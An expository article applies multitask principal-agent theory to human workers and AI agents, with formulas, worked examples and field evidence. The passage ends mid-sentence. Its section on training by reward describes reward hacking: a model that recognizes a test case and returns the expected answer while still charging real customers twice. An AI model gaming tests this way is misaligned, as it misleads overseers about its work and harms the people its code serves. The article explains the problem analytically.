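# Multitask Incentive Problems and Limiting Delegation to Measurable Work

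## Principals, agents and the measurement of work

A multitask incentive problem arises when someone delegates a job with several parts and can measure the results of only some of them. A strong reward for the measurable parts draws attention away from the others. Economists developed the theory for employees, contractors and managers. It is now also relevant to AI systems, because companies delegate work to them and developers train them by rewarding results they can score.

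In economics, the principal is the person or organization that delegates work and benefits from it, and the agent is whoever does the work. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), identifies this relationship between employee and manager, lawyer and client, doctor and patient, and chief executive and board. Computing has since borrowed the word for "AI agents", which are AI systems that act over many steps. An AI agent is also an agent in the economic sense when someone delegates work to it.

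Ellingsen, Persson and Persson (2016), in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016*, attribute the incentive problem to the combination of conflicting interests between principal and agent and the principal's inability to observe everything the agent does. If either condition is absent, the problem mostly disappears. An employer could pay everyone a fixed salary if staff always acted in the common interest, or if the employer could see every action and refuse to pay for the wrong ones.

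### A payments service

Consider a team that maintains a payments service, the software an online shop uses to charge its customers' cards. The company is the principal, and the head of the team decides on its behalf. The agent is an engineer or an AI agent that does an engineer's work.

The job has two parts. One is fixing the faults that customers and colleagues report. Automated tests measure this part by feeding the service prepared cases and comparing each outcome with the correct one. The other part is keeping the code understandable for the next engineer, which nobody measures.

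Suppose the service charges some customers twice when their connection drops. An engineer can add a few lines that catch this exact case, or spend two days reorganizing the code that records payments so that the repair fits in cleanly. Both versions pass the tests. But after forty quick repairs, the code is full of special cases, and whoever inherits it may need a week to find the cause of the next fault.

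*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes production workers who must both produce goods and care for the machines they use. Paying them per item may lead them to neglect or abuse the machines. This is one reason for the paper's best-known result, that a fixed wage can be the better contract even where good measures of output exist. The shift of attention towards work the principal rewards, and away from valuable work she does not reward, is called distortion.

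### Noise and the price of risk

A performance measure is a number or verdict on the agent's work that the principal can base a reward on. Most measures are noisy, meaning they depend partly on things outside the agent's control. The payments team may have a run of spelling mistakes to fix on the receipt page one month, and a fault that appears only when two banks' systems record different dates the next. An engineer who works equally hard in both months will look much better in the first.

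*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons 2001) sets out the standard order of events. The principal and agent sign a contract, and the agent then chooses an action that the principal does not see. That action and subsequent chance events determine the result, and the principal pays what the contract specifies. Measured performance is x = e + ε, where e is the agent's effort and ε is noise. The simplest contract pays αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the incentive strength, the amount by which pay rises when measured performance rises by one unit. The engineer earns only the salary if α = 0, and also keeps the full value of each additional repair if α = 1.

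Setting α = 1 is not always best because all of the noise then passes into the worker's pay. Most people dislike this risk and will accept a fluctuating income over a steady one only if it is higher on average. In the model that Holmström uses, the extra amount is ½rα²σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise (its average squared deviation from the mean) and r measures how much the worker dislikes risk. The principal has to pay this amount because the worker can otherwise take a job elsewhere.

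Suppose the measured value of an engineer's repairs varies by about $2,000 a month for reasons she does not control, and r is 0.5 when money is in thousands of dollars. To compensate her for the risk, the company must pay her an extra $1,000 a month at α = 1 but only $250 at α = ½, because this extra pay grows with the square of the incentive strength α.

The best α weighs this charge against the additional work. The agent raises her effort until one more unit costs her exactly α, and the α that then leaves the most for the two sides together is

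α* = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″),

where c″ measures how steeply the cost of additional effort climbs. With the figures above and c″ = 1, α* comes to one third. The engineer then does an extra $333 worth of repairs a month, at a cost in effort of about $56 and a charge for risk of about $111, which leaves a gain of some $167. At full strength she would do $1,000 worth, but the effort would cost $500 and the risk another $1,000, so the two sides would be $500 worse off than with no incentive at all. Noisier measures call for weaker rewards.

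According to *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, the usual test of this theory is whether firms use less incentive pay in more uncertain environments. Prendergast (1999) judged the results mixed, with some studies supporting the prediction and others finding little evidence for it.

A principal can also reduce the noise in a performance measure. Ellingsen, Persson and Persson give the example of a manager whose pay depends on her firm's share price. It is better to compare that price with those of similar firms, because this removes much of the luck they all share.

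A linear contract also has the practical advantage of removing a bonus target's incentive to delay work. Holmström describes a salesperson who gets a lump-sum bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, if she has already reached the target or can no longer reach it, she has reason to push sales into the next month. An engineer with a bonus for her twentieth repair would have the same reason to delay the twenty-first. Under a constant α, the next repair adds the same amount to her pay however many she has already done.

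Averaging a performance measure over enough months removes its noise but doesn't make it complete. Gibbons distinguishes the agent's total contribution, which is everything the principal cares about apart from wages, from the performance measure on which she can base a contract. If an activity contributes but doesn't change the measure, as with writing tidy code, pay based on the measure gives no incentive to do it. If an activity raises the measure without contributing, the principal still pays for it. For example, an engineer paid by the number of reports closed might split one fault into three reports and close each of them.

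A measure that usually rises and falls with a worker's contribution can still be a bad one, because its quality depends on the behaviour it induces. Gibbons observes that a division's accounting earnings and its firm's share price both follow the business cycle, but earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager whose bonus depends on earnings has reason to neglect the long run.

### Codifiable, measurable, verifiable

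A task is codifiable if someone can write its steps down as explicit rules. It is measurable if someone can score its result, and verifiable if someone can check the result reliably without too much effort or expense. A task can have any one of these properties without the others, though people often treat them as the same.

A payments team must occasionally retire a secret key, the long number that protects its messages to the bank. A checklist covers every step, so the task is codifiable. The goal is to leave no copy of the key anywhere, including on old laptops and in forgotten backups, but nobody can score that result or confirm it at a reasonable cost.

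After a shop charges a customer's card twice, it can measure the work of calming her by asking for a rating from one to five. But the rating is a poor check on the quality of that work, and no rulebook captures how to do it well. Holmström points out that consumer feedback is selective: people with unhappy experiences complain more often, some customers have just had a bad day, and some of the most important ones have no time to answer.

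A proof of a new mathematical theorem can be verified even though nobody can write down the steps for finding it. A competent reader or a proof-checking program can go through the finished proof line by line and judge it right or wrong, with no degrees of merit in between. The distinction between verifying work and scoring it is less sharp here, though, because a yes-or-no verdict is already a crude score, and averaging such verdicts over many examples gives a graded one, as Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*.

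In economics, "verifiable" usually describes a fact that a court or other third party can confirm, so that a formal contract can depend on it. Writers on AI use the word more broadly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, defines verifiability as the relative difficulty and cost of validating an outcome, with mathematical proofs at the easy end and open-ended research at the hard end. By this definition, the verifiability of fixing faults in the payments service depends mostly on how thorough its tests are. Keeping the code understandable is much harder to verify, but an experienced colleague could form a sound opinion by spending an afternoon reading every change.

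The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom zby quotes in *The verifiability gradient*, ties the distinction to a change in software, in which conventional programs easily automate what people can specify and trained programs easily automate what they can verify. Training opens up a good deal of work to automation because people can do many things they cannot put into words, which is known as Polanyi's paradox.

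### Training by reward

A language model is a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers and produces text, including computer code, piece by piece. Developers first adjust the numbers until the model predicts existing text well. They can then train it by reward, which is called reinforcement learning.

The developers might give the model a copy of the payments service with a known fault and have it attempt a repair sixty-four times. The attempts differ because each involves chance. An evaluator, which is whatever judges the work, then scores each attempt. It may be a person, a test, a program or another model; here it is the set of automated tests. If nine attempts pass, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in those nine more probable and the choices in the other fifty-five less probable. The developers repeat this procedure many thousands of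 times with other faults.

In 2025, training against automatically checkable rewards became a major new stage in building language models, according to a review by Karpathy that Willison (2025) excerpted on his weblog. Karpathy's conditions for a suitable task follow from the training procedure. Developers must be able to start a fresh attempt, attempts must use few resources, and scoring must be automatic.

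"Reward" is a slightly misleading word for the number used to adjust the model during training, because the model receives no pay. If that number depends only on whether the code passes the tests, a clean repair and a tangled one that both pass get the same reward, and the training does nothing to favour readable code.

A worse outcome is reward hacking, in which a trained system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A model asked to fix double billing might write code that recognizes the test case and returns the expected answer but still charges real customers twice. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reward hacking, in which the system exploits a loophole in its objective, from reward misspecification, in which the designers mistakenly give it an imperfect or incomplete objective.

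### Autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The system takes a step, receives the result and chooses the next step. Its autonomy depends on how many steps it takes, and with what permissions, before a person checks its work.

Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, give some idea of the number of steps. In late 2025 and early 2026 it typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The threshold for the longest one in a thousand runs rose from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January. Anthropic concedes that time is an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a more capable model may finish the same job sooner. The figures also cover only one company's product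 and predate much of its spread. A later Anthropic study, with data up to April 2026, reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

Users control permissions separately, and by default Claude Code asks for approval before each action. New users turned these requests off entirely in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with less approval in advance and more intervention when something goes wrong.

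Long unsupervised work can be less risky than work done with more supervision. Anthropic had its model Claude rate actions by its customers' AI agents from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine monitoring of a system's health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while releasing repairs to live web applications scored 4.8 and 3.6. These are a model's estimates, so they deserve some caution, but the ordering is plausible. An AI agent that works for an hour on an isolated copy of the payments service can do little harm, while one with permission to change the live service could send out thousands of wrong charges in a single step. Tomašev and colleagues accordingly want stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as executing a financial trade or deleting a database.

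### The order of decisions

Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions. The head of the payments team must first decide how strongly to reward repairs, given that nothing rewards readable code. If no level of reward suits the whole job, she can give repairs to one worker and upkeep to another. A sensible split depends on what she can check and how much effort each check takes. Running the tests takes little effort, while a careful reading of the code takes up an expensive colleague's time. What she can realistically check limits how much freedom she can safely give the worker, including how many steps it may take alone, whether it may access the live service, and whether she prescribes the method or judges only the result. She will still be unable to measure some of the work, so she must also decide what to monitor for signs of damage, such as how long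 a newcomer to the team takes to make a first repair.

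## Setting the strength of rewards when part of a job cannot be measured

Writers on management described the danger of rewarding only part of a job long before economists modelled it. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), which updates a 1975 article, collects examples. Society hopes that professors will teach well, but universities reward them almost entirely for research, partly because publications are easier to demonstrate than teaching. One American insurance company gave its claims staff a 5% raise if their work was outstanding, 3% if it was grossly negligent, and 4% in nearly all other cases. Anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise, so the staff took care to turn up and were fairly indifferent to the rest of their work.

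Kerr advises managers to find out what behaviour they currently reward, and then to reward the behaviour they want. This doesn't help much if nobody can measure that behaviour. Holmstrom and Milgrom asked how strong the reward for the measurable part of a job should be when the rest can't be measured.

### Deriving the best reward

Let t1 be the attention an engineer gives to repairs and t2 the attention she gives to keeping the code readable. B(t1, t2) is the value of this work to the company, and C(t1, t2) is its cost to the engineer, expressed in money. The tests measure only repairs, so measured performance is x = t1 + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ². The company pays αx + β, as in the one-task model.

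To the engineer, this contract is worth her average pay minus the cost of the work and the charge for risk:

αt1 + β − C(t1, t2) − ½rα²σ²

The company receives B(t1, t2) − αt1 − β on average. Adding the two expressions gives the joint surplus, the total gain that the two sides have to share:

B(t1, t2) − C(t1, t2) − ½rα²σ²

Pay cancels out of the joint surplus because it only moves money between the company and the engineer. The company should therefore choose the α that maximizes the joint surplus and use the fixed salary β to divide it. It cannot choose t1 and t2 itself, because the engineer decides where her attention goes once α is set.

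She adds attention to repairs until one more unit costs her exactly α, and attention to readable code until one more unit costs her nothing:

C1 = α and C2 = 0

C1 and C2 are the additional costs of one more unit of t1 and t2, and B1 and B2 are the additional values. When C2 = 0, she still tidies the code, because people in this model enjoy some work and need a reward only to go beyond it. She stops when doing more would become a burden.

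The effect of a higher α on the unmeasured task depends on C12, which is how much an extra unit of attention to one task adds to the cost of the next unit on the other. If C12 is positive, the tasks compete, as when an engineer who has spent all day on repairs finds another hour of tidying more tiresome. If C12 is negative, the tasks support each other, perhaps because she has already read the code around a fault to repair it and can tidy it with little extra effort.

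C11 and C22 measure how quickly the marginal cost of each task rises as she does more of it. When t1 rises by one unit, t2 has to change by −C12/C22 to keep C2 at zero. With this adjustment, the marginal cost of repairs rises at the rate D = C11 − C12²/C22, so raising α by one unit raises t1 by 1/D.

Now suppose the company raises α just enough to get one more unit of attention to repairs. It gains B1, and the engineer bears an additional cost of α. The code loses attention worth B2·C12/C22 if the tasks compete, and gains some if they support each other. This shift in t2 costs the engineer nothing, since C2 = 0. The charge for risk rises by rσ²αD. At the best α the gains and losses balance:

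B1 − α − B2·C12/C22 = rσ²αD

Solving for α gives the result of 1991:

α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22))

The numerator is the value of another unit of repairs minus the value of the readable code it displaces. The denominator reduces the reward when the measure is noisy or the engineer dislikes risk. If the tasks don't affect each other, C12 is zero and the formula becomes the one for a single task. If they compete, the best reward is lower, and it falls further the more the unmeasured task is worth. If they support each other, the best reward is higher.

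The numerator becomes negative when B2·C12/C22 exceeds B1, even though repairs are valuable. The formula then implies that the company should charge the engineer for each repair. But if she can freely lower her measured performance, she will do so to avoid the charge, and the company's best choice is to set α to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this can happen even when the performance measure is perfectly reliable.

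The formula has a term for how the two tasks interact in the engineer's costs but none for how they interact in the company's benefits. A payments service may need both repairs and readable code to be worth anything, which will affect the sizes of B1 and B2. But rewarding one task draws attention from the other because both take the same person's time and patience.

### A worked example

As an illustration, let the engineer's cost be

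C = ½t1² + ½t2² + ½t1t2 − t1 − t2

The last two terms make the first units of work pleasant, and ½t1t2 makes extra work on one task less pleasant the more she does of the other. C11 and C22 are 1, and C12 is ½. There is no noise, so risk does not matter. She chooses t1 and t2 so that t1 + ½t2 − 1 = α and t2 + ½t1 − 1 = 0, which gives t1 = (2 + 4α)/3 and t2 = 1 − ½t1. Each unit of attention to repairs is always worth 1 to the company.

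| Reward α | Attention to repairs | Attention to readable code | Surplus if a unit of readable code is worth 1 | Surplus if it is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| ½ | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If readable code is worth as much as repairs, the best reward is 1 − ½ = ½, half of what a repair is worth. If readable code is worth twice as much, the best reward is 1 − 2 × ½ = 0. Moving from no reward to full reward would then triple the engineer's attention to repairs and increase their total attention by half, from 1.33 to 2.00, but the surplus would fall by a quarter. Someone who looked only at the number of repairs, or at how busy the team was, would conclude that the reward was working.

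A weak reward limits the loss but does not remove it. If the company could also measure readable code and pay the full value of each task, the surplus would be 2.67 in the first case and 4.67 in the second. A perfect measure of readable code would add 0.50 or 2.00 to the surplus, depending on how valuable that code is.

Noise lowers the best reward further. With the risk figures from the earlier one-task example (rσ² = 2), the best reward in the first case drops from 1/2 to 1/5, compared with 1/3 when repairs were the only task.

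The result reverses if the tasks support each other. If the term ½t1t2 has the opposite sign, both tasks are still worth 1 and there is no noise, the best reward is 1.5. The company should pay one and a half times what a repair is worth because each repair also makes tidying easier. The surplus is then 7.50, compared with 7.33 at a reward of 1 and 6.00 with no reward.

A real company could not simply put its own numbers into the formula, because it would need to know the value of something it doesn't measure and how much its engineers' tasks interfere with each other. It may still have a good idea of whether the tasks compete and whether neglecting the code would be expensive, which is enough to decide whether to raise or lower the reward.

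Many companies have some measure of the difficult part, such as a colleague's rating of the code. Holmström describes two ways to encourage such work. The direct way is to reward the poor measure, which makes the worker's pay vary with its noise. The indirect way is to reduce the reward for the task that is easy to measure, so that the worker gives up less by turning to the other one. With a small reduction from full strength, the company loses very little, because the repairs that no longer get done were barely worth the effort. But the company can then get the same attention to readable code with a weaker reward for the noisy rating.

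If the worker only divides a total amount of attention between the two tasks, and the company wants some of both, it has to reward them equally, because otherwise the worker will give all their attention to whichever pays more. A poor measure of one task therefore lowers the reward for both, even if the company can measure the other precisely. If the company cannot measure the second task at all, both rewards are zero.

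### The home contractor

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this last case to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward the builder for finishing on time, even though delays are frequent and can be very disruptive, and a deadline is easy to write into a contract.

Let t1 be the builder's attention to finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, perhaps with some noise. Let t2 be his attention to detail, courtesy and helpful advice, which the homeowner cannot measure. Proposition 1 of the paper makes three assumptions:

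- The builder's cost depends only on his total attention, t1 + t2.
- This cost is lowest at some positive total, T. He works that much willingly and needs a reward only to do more.
- Both kinds of attention are valuable, but a job done with no attention to quality is worth nothing, so B(t1, 0) = 0 for every t1.

According to the proposition, the best linear contract is then a fixed wage (α = 0), even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof compares a fixed wage with a positive reward and with a negative one.

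Under a fixed wage the builder works the total T. He doesn't care how he divides it, since he finds an hour on one task no harder than an hour on the other and neither earns him more. The homeowner can therefore ask for the division she likes best, and he has no reason to refuse. That division has a positive value, B*, so the surplus is B* − C(T).

If α is positive, moving an hour from quality to speed raises the builder's pay without changing his cost. He therefore moves every hour to speed, so t2 = 0 and the job is worth nothing. The surplus is then −C(t1) minus any charge for risk. Because his cost is lowest when his total hours are T, the surplus is at most −C(T), which is less than B* − C(T).

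If α is negative, he spends no time on finishing early and at most T on quality. Under a fixed wage, the homeowner could have asked him to spend all of T on quality, without imposing any risk on him. A negative reward therefore cannot beat the fixed wage, which completes the proof.

Under these assumptions, a one-dollar bonus for finishing on time harms quality as much as a ten-thousand-dollar bonus. That is hard to believe of an actual builder, but it follows from assuming that an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. In the numerical example, attention moved gradually, and half a reward was sometimes better than none. Proposition 1 is the extreme case of a more general argument for weak rewards.

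In support of their explanation, Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that deadline clauses are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardized and buyers can specify and monitor its quality. They also mention that homeowners often change the design during the work, which would nullify a deadline, but they don't test this rival explanation against their own.

### Employees and independent contractors

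The same reasoning can explain why companies usually give employees weaker incentives than they give outside contractors. Suppose the work produces current output, which the principal can measure with some noise, and also affects the value of an asset, such as a machine or the loyalty of a group of customers. Nobody can measure that value until the asset's owner sells or uses it.

An employee works with an asset the company owns, so a reward for output would draw all his attention away from looking after the asset. A contractor owns the asset and already gets the full benefit of taking care of it, so he needs a strong reward for output to balance his attention between the two. Under Proposition 2, if attention to both is valuable enough, the best contract for an employee is a fixed wage, while any arrangement with a contractor that is worth choosing includes a positive reward for output.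 The contractor bears the risk in both the output measure and the value of the asset, so employment becomes the better arrangement as these risks grow or as the worker becomes more averse to risk.

Fast-food chains fit this pattern. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, the owner of a franchised restaurant paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while the manager of an almost identical company-owned restaurant typically received no explicit reward for sales or profit. They also cite research on manufacturers of electronic components, some of which employed their own salespeople in one district and used independent representatives in another. The difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of an in-house sales force. Both comparisons are consistent with the theory, but companies may also have had other reasons for these choices.

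### Distorted measures

The measures discussed so far each record one task accurately, apart from noise, and miss another. A measure can also cover the right tasks but weight them wrongly. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that contracts that base pay on something other than the principal's objective generally fail to produce the best outcome, even when the agent is indifferent to risk.

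In Baker's model, the problem arises because the agent knows something the principal doesn't. Suppose that on half of all days the payments team receives mostly spelling mistakes, and on the other half, faults in payment records. On a spelling day, a unit of effort raises the measure by 1.5 and is worth 0.5 to the company. On a records day, it raises the measure by 0.5 and is worth 1.5. Only the engineer can tell which kind of day it is. Her effort e costs her ½e² a day, and there is no noise.

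On average over the two kinds of day, a unit of effort raises the measure and the company's value by the same amount. But at α = 1 the engineer puts in 1.5 units of effort on spelling days and only 0.5 on records days, the reverse of what the company needs, and the surplus averages 0.125 a day. Lowering α to 0.6, the best level for this measure, raises the average to 0.225. A reward based on the actual value of her work would raise it to 0.625.

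Holmstrom and Milgrom show that different actions in different circumstances are mathematically the same as different tasks, so Baker's problem fits into their model. Let g1 and g2 be the amounts by which a unit of effort on each task raises the measure, and p1 and p2 the amounts by which it raises value. If effort costs ½e1² + ½e2², the agent chooses e1 = αg1 and e2 = αg2, and the best reward is

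α = (p1g1 + p2g2) / (g1² + g2² + rσ²)

At this α the principal and agent obtain the following share of the surplus they could have had with a perfect measure of value:

cos²θ × (g1² + g2²) / (g1² + g2² + rσ²)

Here θ is the angle between the direction in which effort moves the measure, (g1, g2), and the direction in which it moves value, (p1, p2). cos²θ is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the example with the two kinds of day, cos²θ is 0.36, so even the best reward obtains just over a third of the possible surplus.

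The first factor in this expression is the loss from distortion and the second is the loss from noise. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes performance measures with two parameters of this kind. Reducing the noise brings the second factor closer to 1 but doesn't change θ. A principal with a distorted measure has to find a different measure, add another one, or accept a weaker reward.

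A noisy measure can therefore be more useful than a noise-free one. The noise-free measure in the example yields 36% of the possible surplus, while a measure with rσ² = 2 that followed value in the right proportions would yield 56%.

The insurance company in Kerr's article also had a distorted measure. It judged the accuracy of its payments by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers rarely reported being overpaid, so the measure mostly caught underpayments, and new staff soon learned to pay whenever they were in doubt.

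### Assumptions behind the result

The argument for weak rewards depends above all on people doing some useful work without them, because weakening the reward for repairs protects the other task only if the worker is willing to do that task anyway. If the terms −t1 − t2 are removed from the cost in the worked example, the engineer finds even the first unit of work on one task unpleasant once she has begun the other. She then does nothing if there is no reward, and does only repairs if the reward is positive. The best reward is the full value of a repair, and the surplus is 0.50 whether readable code is worth 1 or 2, because the company gets no readable code.

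Kerr accepts that some employees care about doing their job well without a formal reward, but he calls the employer then "only a fortunate bystander". Holmstrom and Milgrom think a contract can protect or destroy this motivation. Their view seems more useful for jobs where the employer would otherwise reward only what is easy to count, although it leaves her dependent on whom she hires.

The fixed wage in Proposition 1 also works only if the worker follows the principal's wishes when he has nothing to gain or lose by doing so. On a fixed salary, an engineer who much prefers inventing new features to tidying old ones is free to neglect the tidying. The company may then have to restrict what she can work on, which is the subject of Propositions 3 and 4.

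Employees on a fixed salary still want promotion and the good opinion of their superiors. Holmström warns that these career incentives can be unbalanced in much the same way as bonuses, because some indicators of performance are more visible than others. If the head of the payments team abolishes the bonus for repairs but promotes whoever closes the most reports, repairs still carry a strong reward. Some firms weaken this incentive by basing raises and promotions on seniority.

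Risk aversion, by contrast, is not essential, since the worked example and the proof of Proposition 1 both hold without it. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that an agent who doesn't mind risk still presents a problem if the principal cannot measure her own benefit well enough to base pay on it. If she could, she could charge him a fixed fee and pay him the full value of that benefit, which would align his interests with hers.

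The linear contract looks like a more arbitrary restriction, as does the assumption that the agent chooses his effort only once. In 1987, Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the two simplifications offset each other. If an agent can adjust his effort continuously as he sees his results accumulate, the best contract under their assumptions is linear in the final result, and he chooses the same effort throughout. They consider the model best suited to analyzing pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. Neglect that leaves a payments system tangled may take longer than that to cause trouble, and the company may have paid for the repairs well before then.

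Finally, the formula applies only when one person does both tasks. If the company can give repairs to one engineer and upkeep to another, a strong reward for repairs no longer draws attention away from upkeep. Propositions 5 to 7 of the 1991 paper show how to divide the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that this isn't always possible, since a worker who has to produce both quantity and quality may always be able to work faster by neglecting detail. An engineer fixing double billing is in this position, because she decides how readable the new code will be as she writes it.

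## What happened when human workers were rewarded for part of their job

A fair test of the multitask theory must measure the part of the job that the employer doesn't, ideally without the workers knowing. Workers who know that someone is checking the quality of their work may keep it up to protect their reputation, even if their pay doesn't depend on it. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, avoided this problem by hiring secret inspectors in five Chinese factories.

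### Secret inspections

The factories, all in Fujian province, made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The 126 workers in the experiment did simple jobs such as packing finished alarms or fitting parts into clock modules. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of the goods and kept no record of who had made the faulty ones. The secret inspectors checked every unit, either in a separate room or after the workers had gone home, and traced each mistake to the worker who made it and the hour it was made.

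After a baseline period of three to eight hours, each worker spent about a day with a bonus and a day without one, in random order. The bonus paid for every unit above an hourly target. The target averaged 24% above baseline output, and the bonus added about 40% to ordinary pay. On the day without a bonus, workers received only a letter encouraging them to work hard.

Output was 16.2% higher with the bonus than with the letter alone. Workers made mistakes in 1.6% of the cases where one was possible, up from 1.2%. When Hong and colleagues compared each worker with herself, they estimated that the bonus increased the defect rate by 72.4%. This percentage is hard to interpret because about a quarter of the hourly records contained no mistakes, so the researchers had to add a tiny number to every record before calculating proportional changes. They found the same pattern without this adjustment.

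Based on the raw averages, the factories produced about a sixth more output but made four more mistakes per thousand opportunities. That may be worthwhile if the mistakes are badly folded instruction sheets, but not if they are loose circuits in burglar alarms.

The letter alone raised output by 9.4% over the baseline, with no significant change in defects when each worker was compared with herself. The workers could evidently speed up somewhat without becoming careless.

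Nearly all the distortion came from the three factories that normally paid a flat hourly wage. In those factories, the bonus raised output by 29.0% relative to the letter, and the defect rate rose by 97.0%. In the two factories that already paid by the piece, output rose by only 3.7% and defects did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues (2018) report the same contrast in the published version.

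One explanation is that workers on piece rates were already near the fastest pace they could keep up. The worked example in the previous section doesn't predict a smaller effect for them, because each increase in α moves the same amount of attention. In Hong and colleagues' model, extra effort becomes harder at an increasing rate, so a second reward moves less attention than the first. But they did not assign ordinary pay at random, and the factories may have differed in other ways. The small effect of an additional bonus also doesn't mean that piece rates are harmless, since quality may have fallen when the factories first introduced them.

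### Exams with and without a bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom opened their 1991 paper with the controversy over paying teachers according to test scores. The critics they describe expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to teach what the tests cover. Two large randomized trials have since tested such rewards, with rather different results.

In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 rural primary schools in western Kenya. In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity offered prizes for good district exam results to teachers in half of the schools, chosen at random. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, were worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary, and every eligible teacher in a winning school received one.

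By the second year, the schools in the program scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula that decided the prizes, enough to move an average pupil past about 9% of the others. About two thirds of this gain came from persuading more pupils to sit the exams. On most papers the formula gave an absent pupil 15 out of 100, while one who turned up and guessed could expect about 25.

The pupils who sat the district exams scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher. They did no better on the charity's own exams, which were not linked to the prizes and mostly asked pupils to fill in blanks instead of choosing between given answers. But the estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the results on the two kinds of exam is not statistically significant.

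Headteachers reported more exam-preparation sessions. But teachers were absent as often as before, about one day in five. Their pupils reported no increase in homework, although 75% of the teachers interviewed said they had assigned more. A year after the program ended, the gain measured by the prize formula had disappeared.

Unlike in the contractor example, nothing that Glewwe and colleagues measured clearly got worse. The teachers added activities that raised the score and otherwise worked much as before. The prize formula was a distorted measure because coaching and exam attendance raised the score without adding much to what pupils knew.

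Glewwe and colleagues also cite American evidence. Koretz estimated that a Kentucky program raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but by much less on another test. In Chicago, Jacob and Levitt estimated in 2003 that 4–5% of elementary school teachers helped their pupils cheat, and that cheating increased after high-stakes testing began. They looked for suspicious runs of questions that a whole class had answered correctly. The same method revealed little cheating in Kenya, though the charity disqualified one school for a year because its teachers had colluded with the exam supervisors.

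Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found much broader gains in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They randomly assigned 300 rural government schools to receive bonuses for individual teachers, a bonus based on the whole school's results, or no bonus. The bonus rose in proportion to pupils' average improvement in maths and language beyond a small threshold, and the researchers set it to average about 3% of a teacher's annual salary.

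After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.17 ahead in language. They were also 0.11 ahead in science and 0.18 ahead in social studies, although teachers received no bonus for either subject. They did better on both unfamiliar and textbook-style questions, so coaching is unlikely to explain all of the gains.

Muralidharan (2011) later reported on pupils who had spent all five years of primary school under the individual bonus. Their lead had grown to 0.54 standard deviations in maths and 0.35 in language, and to 0.52 in science and 0.30 in social studies.

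### How a bonus in one subject can help another

Working on one task can make it easier for the worker to do more of another, as it does when C12 is negative. But learning one subject can also help pupils with another, even if the teacher gives the second subject no more attention.

As an illustration, let t1 be attention to language and t2 attention to social studies, and let progress in social studies be t2 + kt1, where k measures how much better reading helps. When t1 rises by one unit, t2 changes by −C12/C22, as before, so progress in social studies changes by

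k − C12/C22

If the two subjects compete for the teacher's time and C12/C22 is ½, social studies still improves as long as k is more than ½. In the formula for the best reward, k raises B1, the value of another unit of attention to language, and therefore the best reward for language.

The Indian results fit this second explanation. When Muralidharan and Sundararaman compared pupils who had made the same progress in maths and language, those in the bonus schools did no better in science or social studies. Better language skills mattered most, particularly for social studies. In the second year, the bonus schools were 0.054 standard deviations behind in science on this comparison, which may mean that science lost some attention, but the estimate is only weakly significant. The comparison is also less reliable than the main experiment, because nobody assigned progress in maths and language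 at random.

The teachers also had time to spare. An earlier national survey had found that a quarter of India's primary teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. The bonus did not improve attendance, but teachers who were present taught more, so they could give more time to maths and language without taking it from other subjects.

The Kenyan gains may have been narrower because of how the reward was designed. Its size probably doesn't explain the difference, since the Kenyan prizes were worth roughly 2–4% of a year's salary. In India, where outside examiners ran the tests, individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations after two years, compared with 0.15 for school-wide bonuses. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that a modest prize for the whole school may encourage low-effort ways of raising the score, while a strong individual reward may encourage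 better teaching.

Science and social studies are also relatively easy to test compared with other unrewarded outcomes. Neither trial measured curiosity or creative thinking, so the critics in the 1991 paper could still be right about those outcomes.

### Weakening the reward for physicians

If a strong reward draws workers' attention away from unrewarded work, a weaker reward should bring some of that attention back. Quebec tried this with its medical specialists, most of whom had been paid a fee for each service. From 1999, hospital departments could switch by unanimous vote to a system that paid CAN$300 per half day plus a reduced fee for each service, which averaged 41% of the old fee.

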